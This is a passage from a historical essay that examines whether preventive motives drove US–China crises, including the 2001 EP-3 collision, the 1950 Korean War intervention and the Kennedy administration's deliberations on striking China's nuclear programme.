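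Soon after nine in the morning on 1 April, the same fighter collided with an EP-3 about 70 miles off Hainan. The fighter crashed into the sea, and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The EP-3 fell 5,000 to 8,000 feet before its crew regained control and landed at a Chinese naval airfield on the island, where China detained all 24 of them. Beijing said the American plane had turned suddenly into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service, in *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), judged it more likely that Wang made a fatal error during a close pass. The two countries still give very different accounts of the incident, according to CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026).

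An American official who worked on the crisis recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the first concern was to learn the crew's condition and seek their early release. But about 12 hours passed before Chinese diplomats met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The US Pacific Command publicly asked China to return the crew and aircraft at once and to help with repairs. On 2 April President George W. Bush publicly complained about the delay in giving diplomats access to the crew, and the Pentagon moved three destroyers closer to Hainan. Jiang replied the next day that the United States must take full responsibility, apologise and stop all surveillance flights near China's coast.

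Both governments then began to limit the dispute. The White House withdrew the destroyers, rejected a proposal to send an aircraft carrier group and put the State Department in charge of the talks. It also avoided calling the crew "hostages". Chinese leaders had concluded early on that the collision was an accident and that they should settle the matter as soon as possible. With the 1999 riots in mind, they kept students off the streets. They also separated the crew's release from the disputes over the aircraft, compensation and the surveillance flights, which they left for later. Wu translates their formula as "you apologize, we release the crew members".

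### The "very sorry" letter

On 4 April the secretary of state, Colin Powell, sent the Chinese vice premier a letter expressing regret for the loss of the pilot. The next day Prueher and Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, worked out a sequence of five steps. The Chinese press would publish a paragraph from Powell's letter, Prueher would deliver a formal letter, and China would release the crew. The two sides would then meet to discuss how to prevent accidents, and finally China would return the aircraft.

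Drafting the formal letter took four days. China wanted an apology (*daoqian*) for the pilot's death and for the landing on Hainan without permission. According to Wu, *daoqian* is more formal than an expression of regret and implies willingness to take responsibility. The Americans would not apologise for anything connected with the collision. Their wording moved from "regret" to "sorry" and finally to "very sorry".

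In the letter that Prueher delivered on 11 April, the United States told the Chinese people and Wang's family that it was "very sorry" for their loss. It was also "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. This second point was narrow and fairly easy to concede. Kirgis (2001), in *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet*, a legal note written the day after the collision, had already noted that the pilot apparently had no spoken permission to land. The letter did not assign blame for the collision. It set a meeting for 18 April and acknowledged that China intended to raise the surveillance flights there, but it committed the United States only to listening.

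Each government gave its own public a different account. Powell had said on American television three days earlier that his country's expressions of sorrow "can't be seen as an apology, accepting responsibility". In Beijing, Tang accepted the letter after his government had spent a week publicly insisting on an apology. He announced that China would let the crew go "out of humanitarian considerations", but he still demanded an end to the flights and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, wrongly implied that the United States had agreed to negotiate about them. The crew left on the morning of 12 April, in time for Easter, which many Americans had come to see as a deadline.

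### The aircraft and the flights

The letter had settled little, as the remaining disputes show, but this did not matter much. At the meeting on 18 and 19 April, China refused to return the aircraft. On 7 May the United States resumed surveillance flights off the Chinese coast while the EP-3 was still on Hainan. China responded by announcing that the EP-3 could not fly home, though the Pentagon thought it could be repaired on the spot and preferred to do that. American technicians had to cut off the wings, tail and engines, and a Russian cargo plane carried the last large piece out of China on 3 July.

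On 30 June, a few days before that flight, China sent a bill for about $1 million, which included the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567 and called the figure non-negotiable, but China rejected it. Neither government let the dispute become another confrontation.

The disagreement about surveillance was more serious. China's foreign ministry stressed that the collision had taken place above China's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls natural resources, and said that the American aircraft had threatened China's security. According to the Congressional Research Service, international law clearly allows aircraft to fly freely beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast. American officials also pointed out that China flew surveillance missions of this kind itself. The letter did not change either side's legal position.

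### Why an apology and a release were enough

In Wu's view, China puts great weight on sovereignty, national dignity and symbolic gestures in a crisis, while the United States is more utilitarian. In 2001 Beijing wanted an apology, and Washington wanted its 24 detained crew members back. Each could give the other what it most wanted by making what it saw as a small concession, so a bargain was possible even though they disagreed about almost everything else.

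Each government could also make its concession without help from a third country or a future government. Clinton could apologise, and China could put the aircrew on an aeroplane. The other side could see within hours whether this had happened. Clinton could not usefully withdraw his apology afterwards, and China could not recapture an aircrew in Guam. Neither side therefore had to rely on the kind of promise that creates Fearon's commitment problem.

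Neither country gave up much in material terms. The United States paid $32.5 million for the Belgrade bombing, about 40 per cent of the deputy secretary of state's $80 million estimate for a single EP-3. By releasing the EP-3's crew, China gave up leverage that was already declining, since holding them longer would have angered Congress and hurt a relationship that Chinese leaders wanted to keep stable.

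The concessions did not make the recipient more dangerous either. An apology might have had legal or diplomatic consequences, which the American drafters took care to limit. Apologizing for landing without verbal clearance could not help China argue that the flights themselves were improper, as admitting fault for the collision could have. American aircraft were back off the coast within a month.

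Ambiguous wording helped because face depends on what particular audiences believe. Jiang needed Chinese citizens to think that the United States had shown proper remorse, and Bush needed Americans to think that he had not grovelled. Few people in either audience had any reason to compare the two accounts closely. A treaty limiting missiles could hardly work this way, because if two governments read the limit differently, one will soon face missiles that it thought the other had given up.

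Luck also played a part. The EP-3 nearly crashed. If its 24 crew members had died, China would have had nobody to release, and Bush would have faced their grieving families as well as a demand for an apology. The dispute would still have been about face and responsibility, but it would have been much harder to settle.

### Motives in the two disputes

No published record from either episode shows a leader concluding that it was better to fight soon because the military balance would be worse later. Drawing on interviews and Chinese research, Wu reports that China's internal guidelines in April 2001 were to defend sovereignty and dignity, act with restraint and find an early solution. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who had an interest in making Beijing look reasonable, but Beijing's actions were broadly consistent with the guidelines.

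If the embassy bombing was a mistake, as Washington said, it was not part of a preventive strategy on the American side. A preventive motive was more plausible at the time of the collision. The Bush administration had taken office calling China a "strategic competitor", and the Pentagon was planning a major change of strategy with China as its main target. These views reflect concern about a rising rival. If they had governed the handling of the crisis, the White House would probably have kept its ships near Hainan and demanded some limit on Chinese forces. Instead, it sent the ships away and asked for its crew and aircraft back.

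Almost all of China's demands concerned responsibility and respect. An apology, an investigation, punishment and compensation would not have changed American power. China's demand in 2001 for an end to surveillance flights was different because the flights gave the United States information that would be useful in a war. Stopping them would have improved China's position. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible explanations for Beijing's conduct, including a strategy of pushing the American military away from Asia and extending China's defences further out to sea.

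Yet on this reading China was trying to gain influence, whereas a preventive motive requires fear of losing power. China also gave up the demand quickly. It first asked the United States to accept full responsibility, apologise and end the flights, then asked only for an apology in return for releasing the crew, and finally accepted "very sorry". Paul Godwin, who studied both episodes, reached a compatible conclusion. As Scobell and Wortzel summarise his view in their edited volume *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005), Beijing drew out the negotiations to win concessions while avoiding serious damage to the relationship.

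China gained some military knowledge from the collision because it could examine the EP-3 for three months. It probably learned more about what the Americans were listening to and how to hinder them. But China got access to the plane when it landed, without asking for anything, and could have kept studying it after sending the crew home.

Both sides were somewhat hurried, for political reasons. Bush faced anxious families and a restless Congress. Chinese leaders worried about public anger and their wider relations with Washington. Nobody seems to have thought that a delay of weeks or months would change the result of a war.

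### China's debate over "peace and development"

The main objection to this account is that China's anger over an embassy or a pilot may have reflected a deeper fear of American power. There is good evidence of such a fear. In *China Reconsiders Its National Security* (2000), David Finkelstein, an American analyst of the Chinese military, describes a debate that ran from March to at least September 1999 and reached from newspaper readers to the party leadership. He relies on Chinese articles and conversations with people who took part in the debate or followed it, and he acknowledges that the closed official discussions are much harder to reconstruct than the public ones.

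The debate was about Deng Xiaoping's view that the age was one of "peace and development". In the 1960s and 1970s, Mao Zedong had described it as one of "war and revolution", and China had kept its economy and army prepared for an invasion. By 1985 Deng had replaced Mao's formula with his own. He told his generals that war was not imminent and that they should wait at least 20 years, until China was richer and could spend more on its forces. Deng's view was the basis of Chinese policy, because it justified putting economic growth ahead of defence and opening the country to trade with the West.

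NATO's campaign in Kosovo started a debate in China about its security and its relations with the United States, and the embassy bombing drew the public into it. Soon after the bombing, Jiang reportedly asked a Central Committee meeting what it implied for China. Officials then asked government specialists whether peace and development was still the main trend, whether Kosovo was a model for future American interventions, whether China's security had deteriorated, and how to deal with the United States.

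The pessimists pointed to NATO's disregard for the United Nations, a closer American alliance with Japan, and American plans for missile defences, which, if they worked, might let the United States attack even a nuclear-armed country with impunity. Some analysts imagined an American intervention in Tibet or Xinjiang. Optimists replied that a war between great powers was still remote and that China, unlike Serbia, had nuclear weapons and extensive trade with the United States. In August 1999 the scholar Chu Shulong argued explicitly for waiting, because China was so much weaker that a confrontation in the near term would be disastrous.

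By September the leadership had adopted a compromise. It held that three trends had not changed: peace and development, with a gradual movement towards a world of several great powers; economic globalisation; and a general relaxation of tension. Three other trends were new: the growth of "hegemonism" (the usual Chinese term for American domination), more frequent military intervention, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Officials also stopped assuming that the United States was in slow decline and now expected it to remain the only superpower for at least another 15 to 20 years.

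China's leaders had learned that they would be the weaker side for longer than they had hoped. This was bad news, but a preventive motive comes from expecting to become weaker still. They had not reached that conclusion, although the concern about missile defence was a step towards it. A state in this position has little reason to fight early, particularly when it would probably lose.

China's demands after the bombing did not reflect the fear either. Beijing did not ask Washington to abandon missile defence, loosen its alliance with Japan or limit NATO's operations. It even postponed arms control consultations, where it might have raised some of these subjects. Beijing did ask for other things that it was unlikely to get, including severe punishment of American officials in 1999 and an end to surveillance flights in 2001, so it probably did not leave these subjects out just because it was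 too weak to get its way. Its leaders seem more likely to have seen American power as a long-term problem and the bombing as an injury that called for redress.

### More money for the armed forces

Addressing the long-term problem required weapons, and military officers used the debate to argue for a larger share of national spending. One of them complained to Finkelstein, "We have been patient for 20 years. How long must we wait?" In the summer of 1999 the armed forces reportedly received a one-time extra payment of about $1.2 billion. An October 2000 government policy paper described economic growth and stronger defence as two strategic tasks, though defence remained subordinate to growth.

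The bombing's effect on the regular budget is harder to isolate. Official defence spending rose by 12.7 per cent in 2000, which Finkelstein does not consider unusual. The Federation of American Scientists puts the annual increases of the preceding decade at 12 to 13 per cent. Finkelstein expected increases to be a few percentage points higher from 2001, which fits the 18 per cent that Christensen reported for that year. But the bombing was only one cause. In 1998 Jiang had ordered the armed forces to give up their businesses, and they needed money to replace the income. Lee Teng-hui's remarks about "special state-to-state" relations in July 1999 had also renewed concern about Taiwan.

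Some participants in the debate had asked whether war with the United States was unavoidable, but the idea won little support. Most became convinced that the Americans would intervene if China used force against Taiwan, which gave China reason to prepare for such a war and to put it off until it was ready.

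## China's entry into the Korean War in 1950

In October 1950, when the People's Republic was a year old and had hardly begun to build a navy and an air force, it sent an army into Korea to fight American troops. After 1999, by contrast, China's leaders put off any war with the United States until their forces were ready for one. The fighting in Korea lasted until July 1953, and no other confrontation between the two countries has become a large war. Korea is also the case with the best evidence of a preventive motive in Beijing, although some of the same documents contain evidence against one.

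### From Inchon to the Yalu

After 1945 the 38th parallel divided Korea between a communist state in the north and an American-backed one in the south. On 25 June 1950 the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, invaded the South. President Truman sent forces to defend it, under a United Nations command led by General Douglas MacArthur. He also ordered the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which China had been preparing to cross to invade Taiwan.

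*The Sino-Soviet Alliance and China's Entry into the Korean War* (Chen 1992) reconstructs Beijing's response from Chinese memoirs and party documents. The leadership postponed the Taiwan campaign and by early August had moved more than 250,000 troops to the Korean border. Although North Korea still held most of the South, Mao Zedong told the Politburo on 4 August that a victorious United States would become more arrogant and threaten China. He wanted the border army ready by the end of September.

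On 15 September MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and Kim's army began to collapse. South Korean troops crossed the parallel on 30 September, and American troops followed in early October. On 1 October MacArthur demanded unconditional surrender, and Kim asked China for troops. The main Chinese force began to cross the Yalu, the river that separates China from North Korea, on 19 October.

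### The warnings

Beijing first tried to stop the advance with threats. On 30 September Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, declared that China would not stand by while "imperialists" invaded its neighbour. An English-language periodical printed extracts from the speech two weeks later (Zhou 1950). Zhou also gave the Indian ambassador a private warning to pass on through India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. The Chinese foreign ministry issued another public warning around 11 October.

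Zhou received assurances by the same route. In a report of 24 October, printed in his *Selected Works* (2020), he said Nehru had told him that the American, British and French foreign ministers had agreed not to cross the parallel. Bevin later indicated that the troops would stop 40 miles short of the Yalu. Zhou no longer believed such assurances, because the troops had kept advancing after the first one, and he accused the Americans of cheating China again.

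Many American officials concluded that China would not intervene on a large scale. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, argues that most histories make them sound too complacent. He finds that even these officials grew more worried as threats and intelligence reports came in, and that a small minority in the State Department were seriously concerned about crossing into North Korea.

Some 80,000 Chinese soldiers entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November without MacArthur or Washington knowing, according to a US Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. The history's starting date is a few days earlier than Chen's. On 10 November MacArthur's intelligence chief reported a threatening Chinese build-up near the Changjin reservoir. The next day the American commander in the area again directed his Marines north, according to another chapter on Korean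 War Online.

### Mao's telegrams

Historians have two versions of a message from Mao to Stalin dated 2 October. In the version Beijing published, which Chen used, Mao says China has decided to send troops because an American occupation of Korea would be very unfavourable to the whole East. The Russian archives hold a different text, which the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin (1950), forwarded to Stalin, code-named Filippov, in his *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov*.

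In the Russian text, Mao says that he had planned to send several divisions but now thinks the consequences could be extremely serious. He says that his troops are badly equipped and might have to retreat, and that open war with the United States could draw in the Soviet Union and would ruin China's plans for peaceful reconstruction. He thinks it better to be patient and build up China's forces so that they are better placed when war comes, while the Koreans turn to guerrilla fighting. He adds that the Central Committee has not yet made a final decision.

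*Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*, in The Moscow Times, reports that the scholar Alexandre Mansourov compared the two texts. He thought it highly unlikely that the Russian documents were fakes, and more likely that the Chinese text was inaccurate, misdated or never sent. Both texts could be genuine if Mao drafted the Chinese one but did not send it. In that case, Mao would have been leaning towards war while many of his colleagues opposed it.

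According to a summary of the Politburo's discussions on 4 October, on the document site commonprogram.science, most leaders thought intervention was too risky. Mao answered that it would be shameful to stand by, and that the Soviet Union might then stand by if China were in danger. Historians have apparently found no official minutes of the decisive Politburo meetings, only attendance lists, so accounts of who said what depend heavily on later recollections.

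Stalin urged Mao to enter the war, and his reasoning was plainly preventive. In a letter translated by the Digital Archive, an online collection of Cold War documents, he asked for at least five or six Chinese divisions and argued that China and the Soviet Union together were stronger than the United States and Britain. "If a war is inevitable, then let it be waged now," he wrote, and not in a few years, when the United States would have a rearmed Japan as an ally and all of Korea as a bridgehead.

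Mao seemed to accept Stalin's argument. Roshchin reported that Mao told him on 6 October that if China was going to fight, it should fight now, and that he had told the Politburo the same. Stalin later wrote to Kim, in a letter also in the Digital Archive, that Mao had endorsed his main points and promised nine divisions.

Mao ordered troops into Korea on 8 October. Zhou had flown to the Black Sea to arrange Soviet air cover, but Stalin told him the Soviet air force was not ready to fight in Korea. On 12 October Mao halted the crossing, as another telegram from Roshchin shows. The Politburo met the next day and decided to go ahead. Mao still hoped for Soviet aircraft within about two months, but Stalin then said they would stay on the Chinese side of the border. Mao hesitated again on 17 October, waited for Zhou to return with a first-hand report, and then sent the troops across. *China and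 the dispatch of the Soviet Air Force* (Shen, 2010) finds that Stalin did not let his pilots cover the Chinese troops until 12 days after they had entered the war.

### Border, revolution and alliance

Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), the classic American study, attributed the intervention mainly to China's concern for its own security. The official Chinese account is similar. According to China Daily (2025), the United States ignored repeated warnings and bombed China's border region, and China agreed to North Korea's request for help because it wanted to defend its own new republic. Zhou said that half of China's heavy industry was in the northeast, and that half of that industry was within range of enemy bombers. He also counted 12 American intrusions into Chinese airspace in two months.

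Border defence explains the timing of China's entry well, because Beijing committed itself only after Inchon, when a hostile army was heading for the Yalu. It explains less well why Mao was already arguing for intervention in August, when the front was hundreds of miles to the south.

Chen therefore gives more weight to revolution. He thinks Mao saw Korea's fate as tied to revolution in Asia and the wider world, as well as to China's security, and that this is why Mao went ahead even though Stalin had refused air cover. In later work, Chen stressed China's domestic politics. According to a review by the USC U.S.-China Institute, Chen holds that Mao intervened mainly to maintain revolutionary momentum inside China, while Shen concludes that security came first.

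China's alliance with the Soviet Union also mattered. The two countries had signed a mutual defence treaty in February 1950, and Mao needed Soviet weapons. Refusing to help Kim might have cost him Stalin's trust. But the alliance cannot be the whole explanation, since Mao went ahead after Stalin had let him down. Beijing may have been trying to earn future protection more than relying on protection it already had.

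Disagreements among the communist allies made the crisis harder for outsiders to manage. Christensen's book *Worse than a Monolith*, which Xia (2012) introduces in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable Reviews*, argues that deterrence and other coercive diplomacy work less well against divided adversaries. The events of October 1950 seem to fit that argument. China's decision changed several times in two weeks, partly because of what Stalin offered and withdrew, so even an attentive American government would have had trouble predicting it.

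### A hostile army on the river

On the preventive reading, Mao fought because an American army on the Yalu would have left China permanently exposed and made a later war worse. Zhou's report of 24 October is the best source for this. He said China would have to defend more than 500 kilometres of river and keep large numbers of troops there "year after year", without knowing when the enemy might invade. The government had planned to cut military spending from 43 per cent of the budget to 30 per cent in 1951, but guarding the river would make that impossible. Renovating 11 airfields alone would cost the equivalent of more than 500,000 tons of millet, and factories would have to move inland.

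Part of this argument resembles Eisenhower's worry in 1953 about the cost of permanent armament. A simple example shows how that cost can make war attractive. Suppose peace leaves a state with half of what is in dispute, worth 0.5, but guarding that half uses up 0.2 in every period. Peace is then worth 0.3. If the state has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting uses up 0.1, war is worth 0.4. The state therefore fights, even though it does not expect its chance of victory to change.

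But Zhou also made an argument about relative power, which is what Levy's definition requires. He rejected waiting until China's navy and air force were stronger, because the United States would overpower North Korea in the meantime and "the balance of forces would be even more in [the enemy's] favour". He also drew on the history of Japanese expansion, saying that whoever wanted China had first to take the northeast, and whoever wanted the northeast had first to take Korea. Japan had spent 40 years on this, and he expected the Americans to try it in four or five.

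Zhou gave this report five days after the crossing, to a committee of the consultative conference that the Communists had set up with allied parties. He was justifying a decision, so the speech alone is weak evidence of how his colleagues had reached it, but a private document supports part of it. Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, gave the Politburo's reasons on 13 October, while Zhou was still in the Soviet Union. Mao wrote that if the enemy reached the Yalu, the whole northeastern border army would be tied down and the enemy would control the power grid of southern Manchuria. He did not say in the telegram that China would lose a later war, but he described a lasting loss of military freedom and of a source of industrial strength.

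### Applying the four tests

The evidence from private statements is stronger here than for any Chinese decision since 1995. Mao reportedly told the Soviet ambassador and the Politburo that it was better to fight now than later, and on 13 October he described how an American presence on the Yalu would weaken China. But Stalin had made the same point in a letter a day or so before Mao's remark about fighting now, so Mao may have been repeating it. Mao also had reason to agree with Stalin whatever his own view, because he was asking him for aircraft, artillery and tanks.

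China's demands concerned the sources of the threat, which an apology would not have removed. Zhou wanted all foreign troops out of Korea, and he hoped an American setback there would lead to a change in the Taiwan Strait. In the published version of the 2 October telegram, Mao aimed to destroy the American forces in Korea or drive them out.

The United States could probably have ended the crisis at the end of September by halting at the 38th parallel. Zhou said that before Inchon, Chinese leaders had wondered whether the Americans would stop at the parallel and open talks. After the crossing, a promise to stop 40 miles from the Yalu did little to reassure Beijing, because an army that stopped there could advance again at any time. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem. Only a withdrawal would have changed the military position, and Washington had little reason to offer one while it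 was winning.

There is some evidence that Mao would have accepted a pause. On 14 October he told Zhou that Chinese troops would dig in north of the line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, and would not attack for six months if the enemy left them alone. But he meant to use the time to prepare a counter-offensive, so a pause might only have postponed the war.

The record is divided on whether delay would help or hurt China. The Russian version of the 2 October message is an argument for waiting, because China would be better prepared for a later war. Mao's plan of 13 October also relied on time, since he expected Soviet artillery and tanks within six months. By 24 October Zhou was arguing that waiting would make China relatively weaker. These views can be reconciled, because China's own forces would improve with time, but losing North Korea might weaken its position by more than that improvement.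 Leaders could reasonably disagree about which effect was larger, and Mao seems to have changed his mind within a week.

China also faced a closing window, because North Korea was about to fall and could be rescued only while its northern mountains and part of its army remained out of enemy hands. If Mao valued Kim's regime mainly as a fellow revolutionary state, this would have been enough to make him hurry, even if he had no fear about the future balance of power. Pre-emption is a less convincing explanation. Zhou said that the Americans meant to attack China, but he complained that China would have to guard the Yalu without knowing when the attack would come.

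The US government showed no sign of a preventive motive. Officials who doubted that China would fight were not trying to provoke a war with it before it grew stronger.

Chinese leaders feared that their military position would worsen, and they used this fear to argue for fighting at once. It is much less certain that the fear was their main reason, because Mao was inclined to intervene before the border was in danger, and revolutionary commitment and the alliance also gave him reasons to intervene. The intervention therefore had a preventive motive, but the evidence does not establish that it was a preventive war in Levy's stricter sense.

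### The exception in the record

Even this limited finding about 1950 makes it false to say that neither government had a clear preventive motive in any US–China crisis. The available evidence supports that claim for 1995–96, 1999 and 2001, but the exception was a war in which very large numbers of people died.

One case cannot show how often a preventive motive leads to war, particularly when several other causes were at work and an American army was advancing on China's border. Military inferiority gave China a good reason to hold back in 1996, but the Korean case weakens it as an explanation for the peace. China was at least as inferior in 1950, when it had almost no navy or air force and its opponent had nuclear weapons, and it fought anyway. Its leaders' expectations about delay may explain the difference. In the 1990s they thought waiting would make China stronger, whereas by mid-October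 1950 they had come to think it would leave China worse off.

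## The American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme, 1960–64

In 1950 Chinese leaders came to believe that waiting would weaken their military position. In the early 1960s some American leaders had a similar fear about China, which was building an atomic bomb. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed destroying the programme, asked the armed forces for plans and sought Soviet cooperation. They did nearly all of this in secret, so the episode never became a public crisis and will be missed by anyone who studies only those.

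*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs the debate using evidence that includes minutes, memoranda and diaries. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson wrote it as analysts at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents.

### China's bomb and the American estimates

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during the first Taiwan Strait crisis. He told the Politburo the next year that China had to have the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied", as Burr records in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014). The Soviet Union helped at first, but its cooperation began to break down in June 1959, and China never received the sample bomb it had been promised.

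American analysts struggled to work out when China would have a bomb and where it was making the material for it. In December 1960 the CIA's best guess for a first test was 1963, while Air Force planners thought it might come as early as late 1961. Satellites and U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan then brought back more photographs. In March 1963 a U-2 found a plant at Baotou, in northern China, that analysts took for a reactor producing plutonium. They assumed that China would use plutonium in its first bomb, as all the existing nuclear powers had.

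In fact China was enriching uranium at another plant, in Lanzhou. American officials had photographs of this plant too, but they calculated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade material. The plant was actually months away from producing enough for a bomb. Baotou came up repeatedly as a target, but a raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

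### Kennedy's alarm

According to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". On 10 January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director, John McCone, that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be prepared to act unless China gave up its programme. Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that his main purpose in negotiating a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He said the Chinese would be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond".

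He said something similar at a press conference on 1 August. He acknowledged that China would need some years to become a full nuclear power, but said he would like to take steps now to make this less likely.

Kennedy was thus comparing the present with a more dangerous future and drawing a conclusion about when to act. The United States was far stronger than China, but acquiring nuclear weapons is the kind of limited gain that Levy counts as a power shift. The American aim also concerned the source of China's future strength, so no apology or policy statement from Beijing would have satisfied it.

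In 1961 State Department officials expected the political and psychological effects of a Chinese bomb to be more serious than the military ones, because other Asian governments might come to terms with Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. Officials also worried that India and Japan would want bombs of their own. The fear closest to Levy's definition appears in an intelligence estimate of July 1963. The estimate did not predict that China would adopt a general policy of aggression, but it said that China's leaders would probably believe that the United States had become more reluctant to intervene on the Asian mainland, and would behave more assertively.

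### Plans for an attack

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might induce China to sign a test ban. They replied on 29 April with a long list that began with diplomacy and propaganda and went on to sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Taiwan's forces, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target.

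The acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, advised against most of this, although Franz-Stefan Gady, writing in The Diplomat in 2017, quotes him as saying that with a Chinese bomb on the way, "the natural answer was sooner rather than later". In his covering memorandum, LeMay called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the fighting might escalate, and Beijing might not keep to a test ban it had signed under pressure. This last point is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, though LeMay used it to argue against coercion. He thought the prospects would be much better with Soviet help.

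On 31 July William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of defense, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would do the most damage to the Chinese programme and delay it longest. They finished the plan in mid-December, after Kennedy's assassination. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants. By then William Bundy was unsure whether anything was "really feasible", according to Burr, and he suggested passing the problem to the committee that oversaw covert operations.

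### Looking for partners in Moscow and Taipei

Kennedy had raised the prospect of a nuclear China with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, without success. By 1963 the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was much worse, and American officials tried again. In May McGeorge Bundy proposed a private exchange of views to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin wanted to talk about Germany instead. He said that Washington's plan for a NATO missile force in which West Germany would have a share made it harder for Moscow to deal with China's nuclear ambitions.

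A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). He described steps that began with political persuasion by Moscow and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought the Soviet leaders would agree only if Washington dropped the NATO force or changed it substantially. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that this was impossible at the time because the allies were too deeply involved.

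At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the director of the government's arms control agency, said that with Soviet cooperation the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. Burr points out that nobody has explained how the United States or the Soviet Union could have bombed plants deep inside China by accident.

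W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, arrived in Moscow on 14 July to conclude the test ban. Kennedy had instructed him to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all", and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He could not single out Beijing, because France also rejected the test ban. He also said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off ideological talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not risk discussing action against another communist state.

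Taiwan was a far more willing partner. Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, who ran the island's security services, visited Washington in September 1963 and proposed commando raids on the nuclear plants, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. Chiang answered that CIA officials thought the operation feasible. Kennedy wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, and asked for better intelligence first.

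McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group, but details of its work are not available. That autumn a Taiwanese crew under American direction tried unsuccessfully to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor there was running. A running reactor would have been off limits for an attack.

### How serious was Kennedy?

The historian Gordon Chang first documented the administration's interest in using force in 1988. McGeorge Bundy dismissed it in a book that year as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson side with Chang and show that Bundy himself had passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA, held secret talks with Chiang and approached the Soviet ambassador. Gady thinks it is unclear how committed Washington ever was to a military option.

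The Joint Chiefs drew up a plan, so the debate clearly went beyond talk. But armed forces prepare for many operations they never carry out, and Kennedy's questions to Chiang showed doubts. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an anonymous aeroplane to destroy the plants, which suggests a strong wish more than a decision. Burr and Richelson describe no order to attack. Some files are still closed, and Kennedy died before anyone had given him a thorough analysis of what an attack would achieve. He therefore seems to have had a preventive motive, but nobody can know whether he would have acted on it.

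### Robert Johnson's studies

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, wrote that analysis. His first study examined what a Chinese bomb would change. The June 1963 draft was more than 200 pages long, and a shorter version circulated widely in October.

He concluded that for the indefinite future a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia. Of the two countries, only the United States could strike the other's territory. Chinese leaders would know that a nuclear attack on a neighbour might bring devastating retaliation, so they were very unlikely to use the bomb first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He thought they wanted it as a deterrent and would remain as careful as before. He thought the main danger was that frightened neighbours would accommodate Beijing,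 which Washington could limit by reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces in the region to respond quickly.

Rusk liked the study. Robert Komer, who worked for McGeorge Bundy, told him that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, which considered four ways to carry out the attack. Destroying the plants completely in an American air raid would take too many sorties. Taiwan's air force could not carry out a raid by itself, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help. Sabotage by agents on the ground was impossible because there were none. A team of about 100 men parachuted in from Taiwan could do great damage, but destroying several plants would require nearly simultaneous raids, which would be hard to manage.

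He saw real advantages in a successful attack, which would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and perhaps discourage Japan as well. But his conclusions, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, were firmly negative. He judged that a Chinese nuclear force was not important enough to justify serious political damage or high military risks. An attack would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. American photographs of China were incomplete, so even a successful raid might miss a plant and fail to prevent a test. The best occasion for an attack, if there was one, would be a war that China had started.

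Walt Rostow, the head of the council, sent the study to the White House with a note saying he believed it represented the "broad consensus" of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency. McGeorge Bundy was not convinced, and complained that another of Rostow's papers, which summarised Robert Johnson's thinking, "defused the issue too much". Rusk nevertheless sent President Lyndon Johnson a short summary at the end of the month.

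### The decision of September 1964

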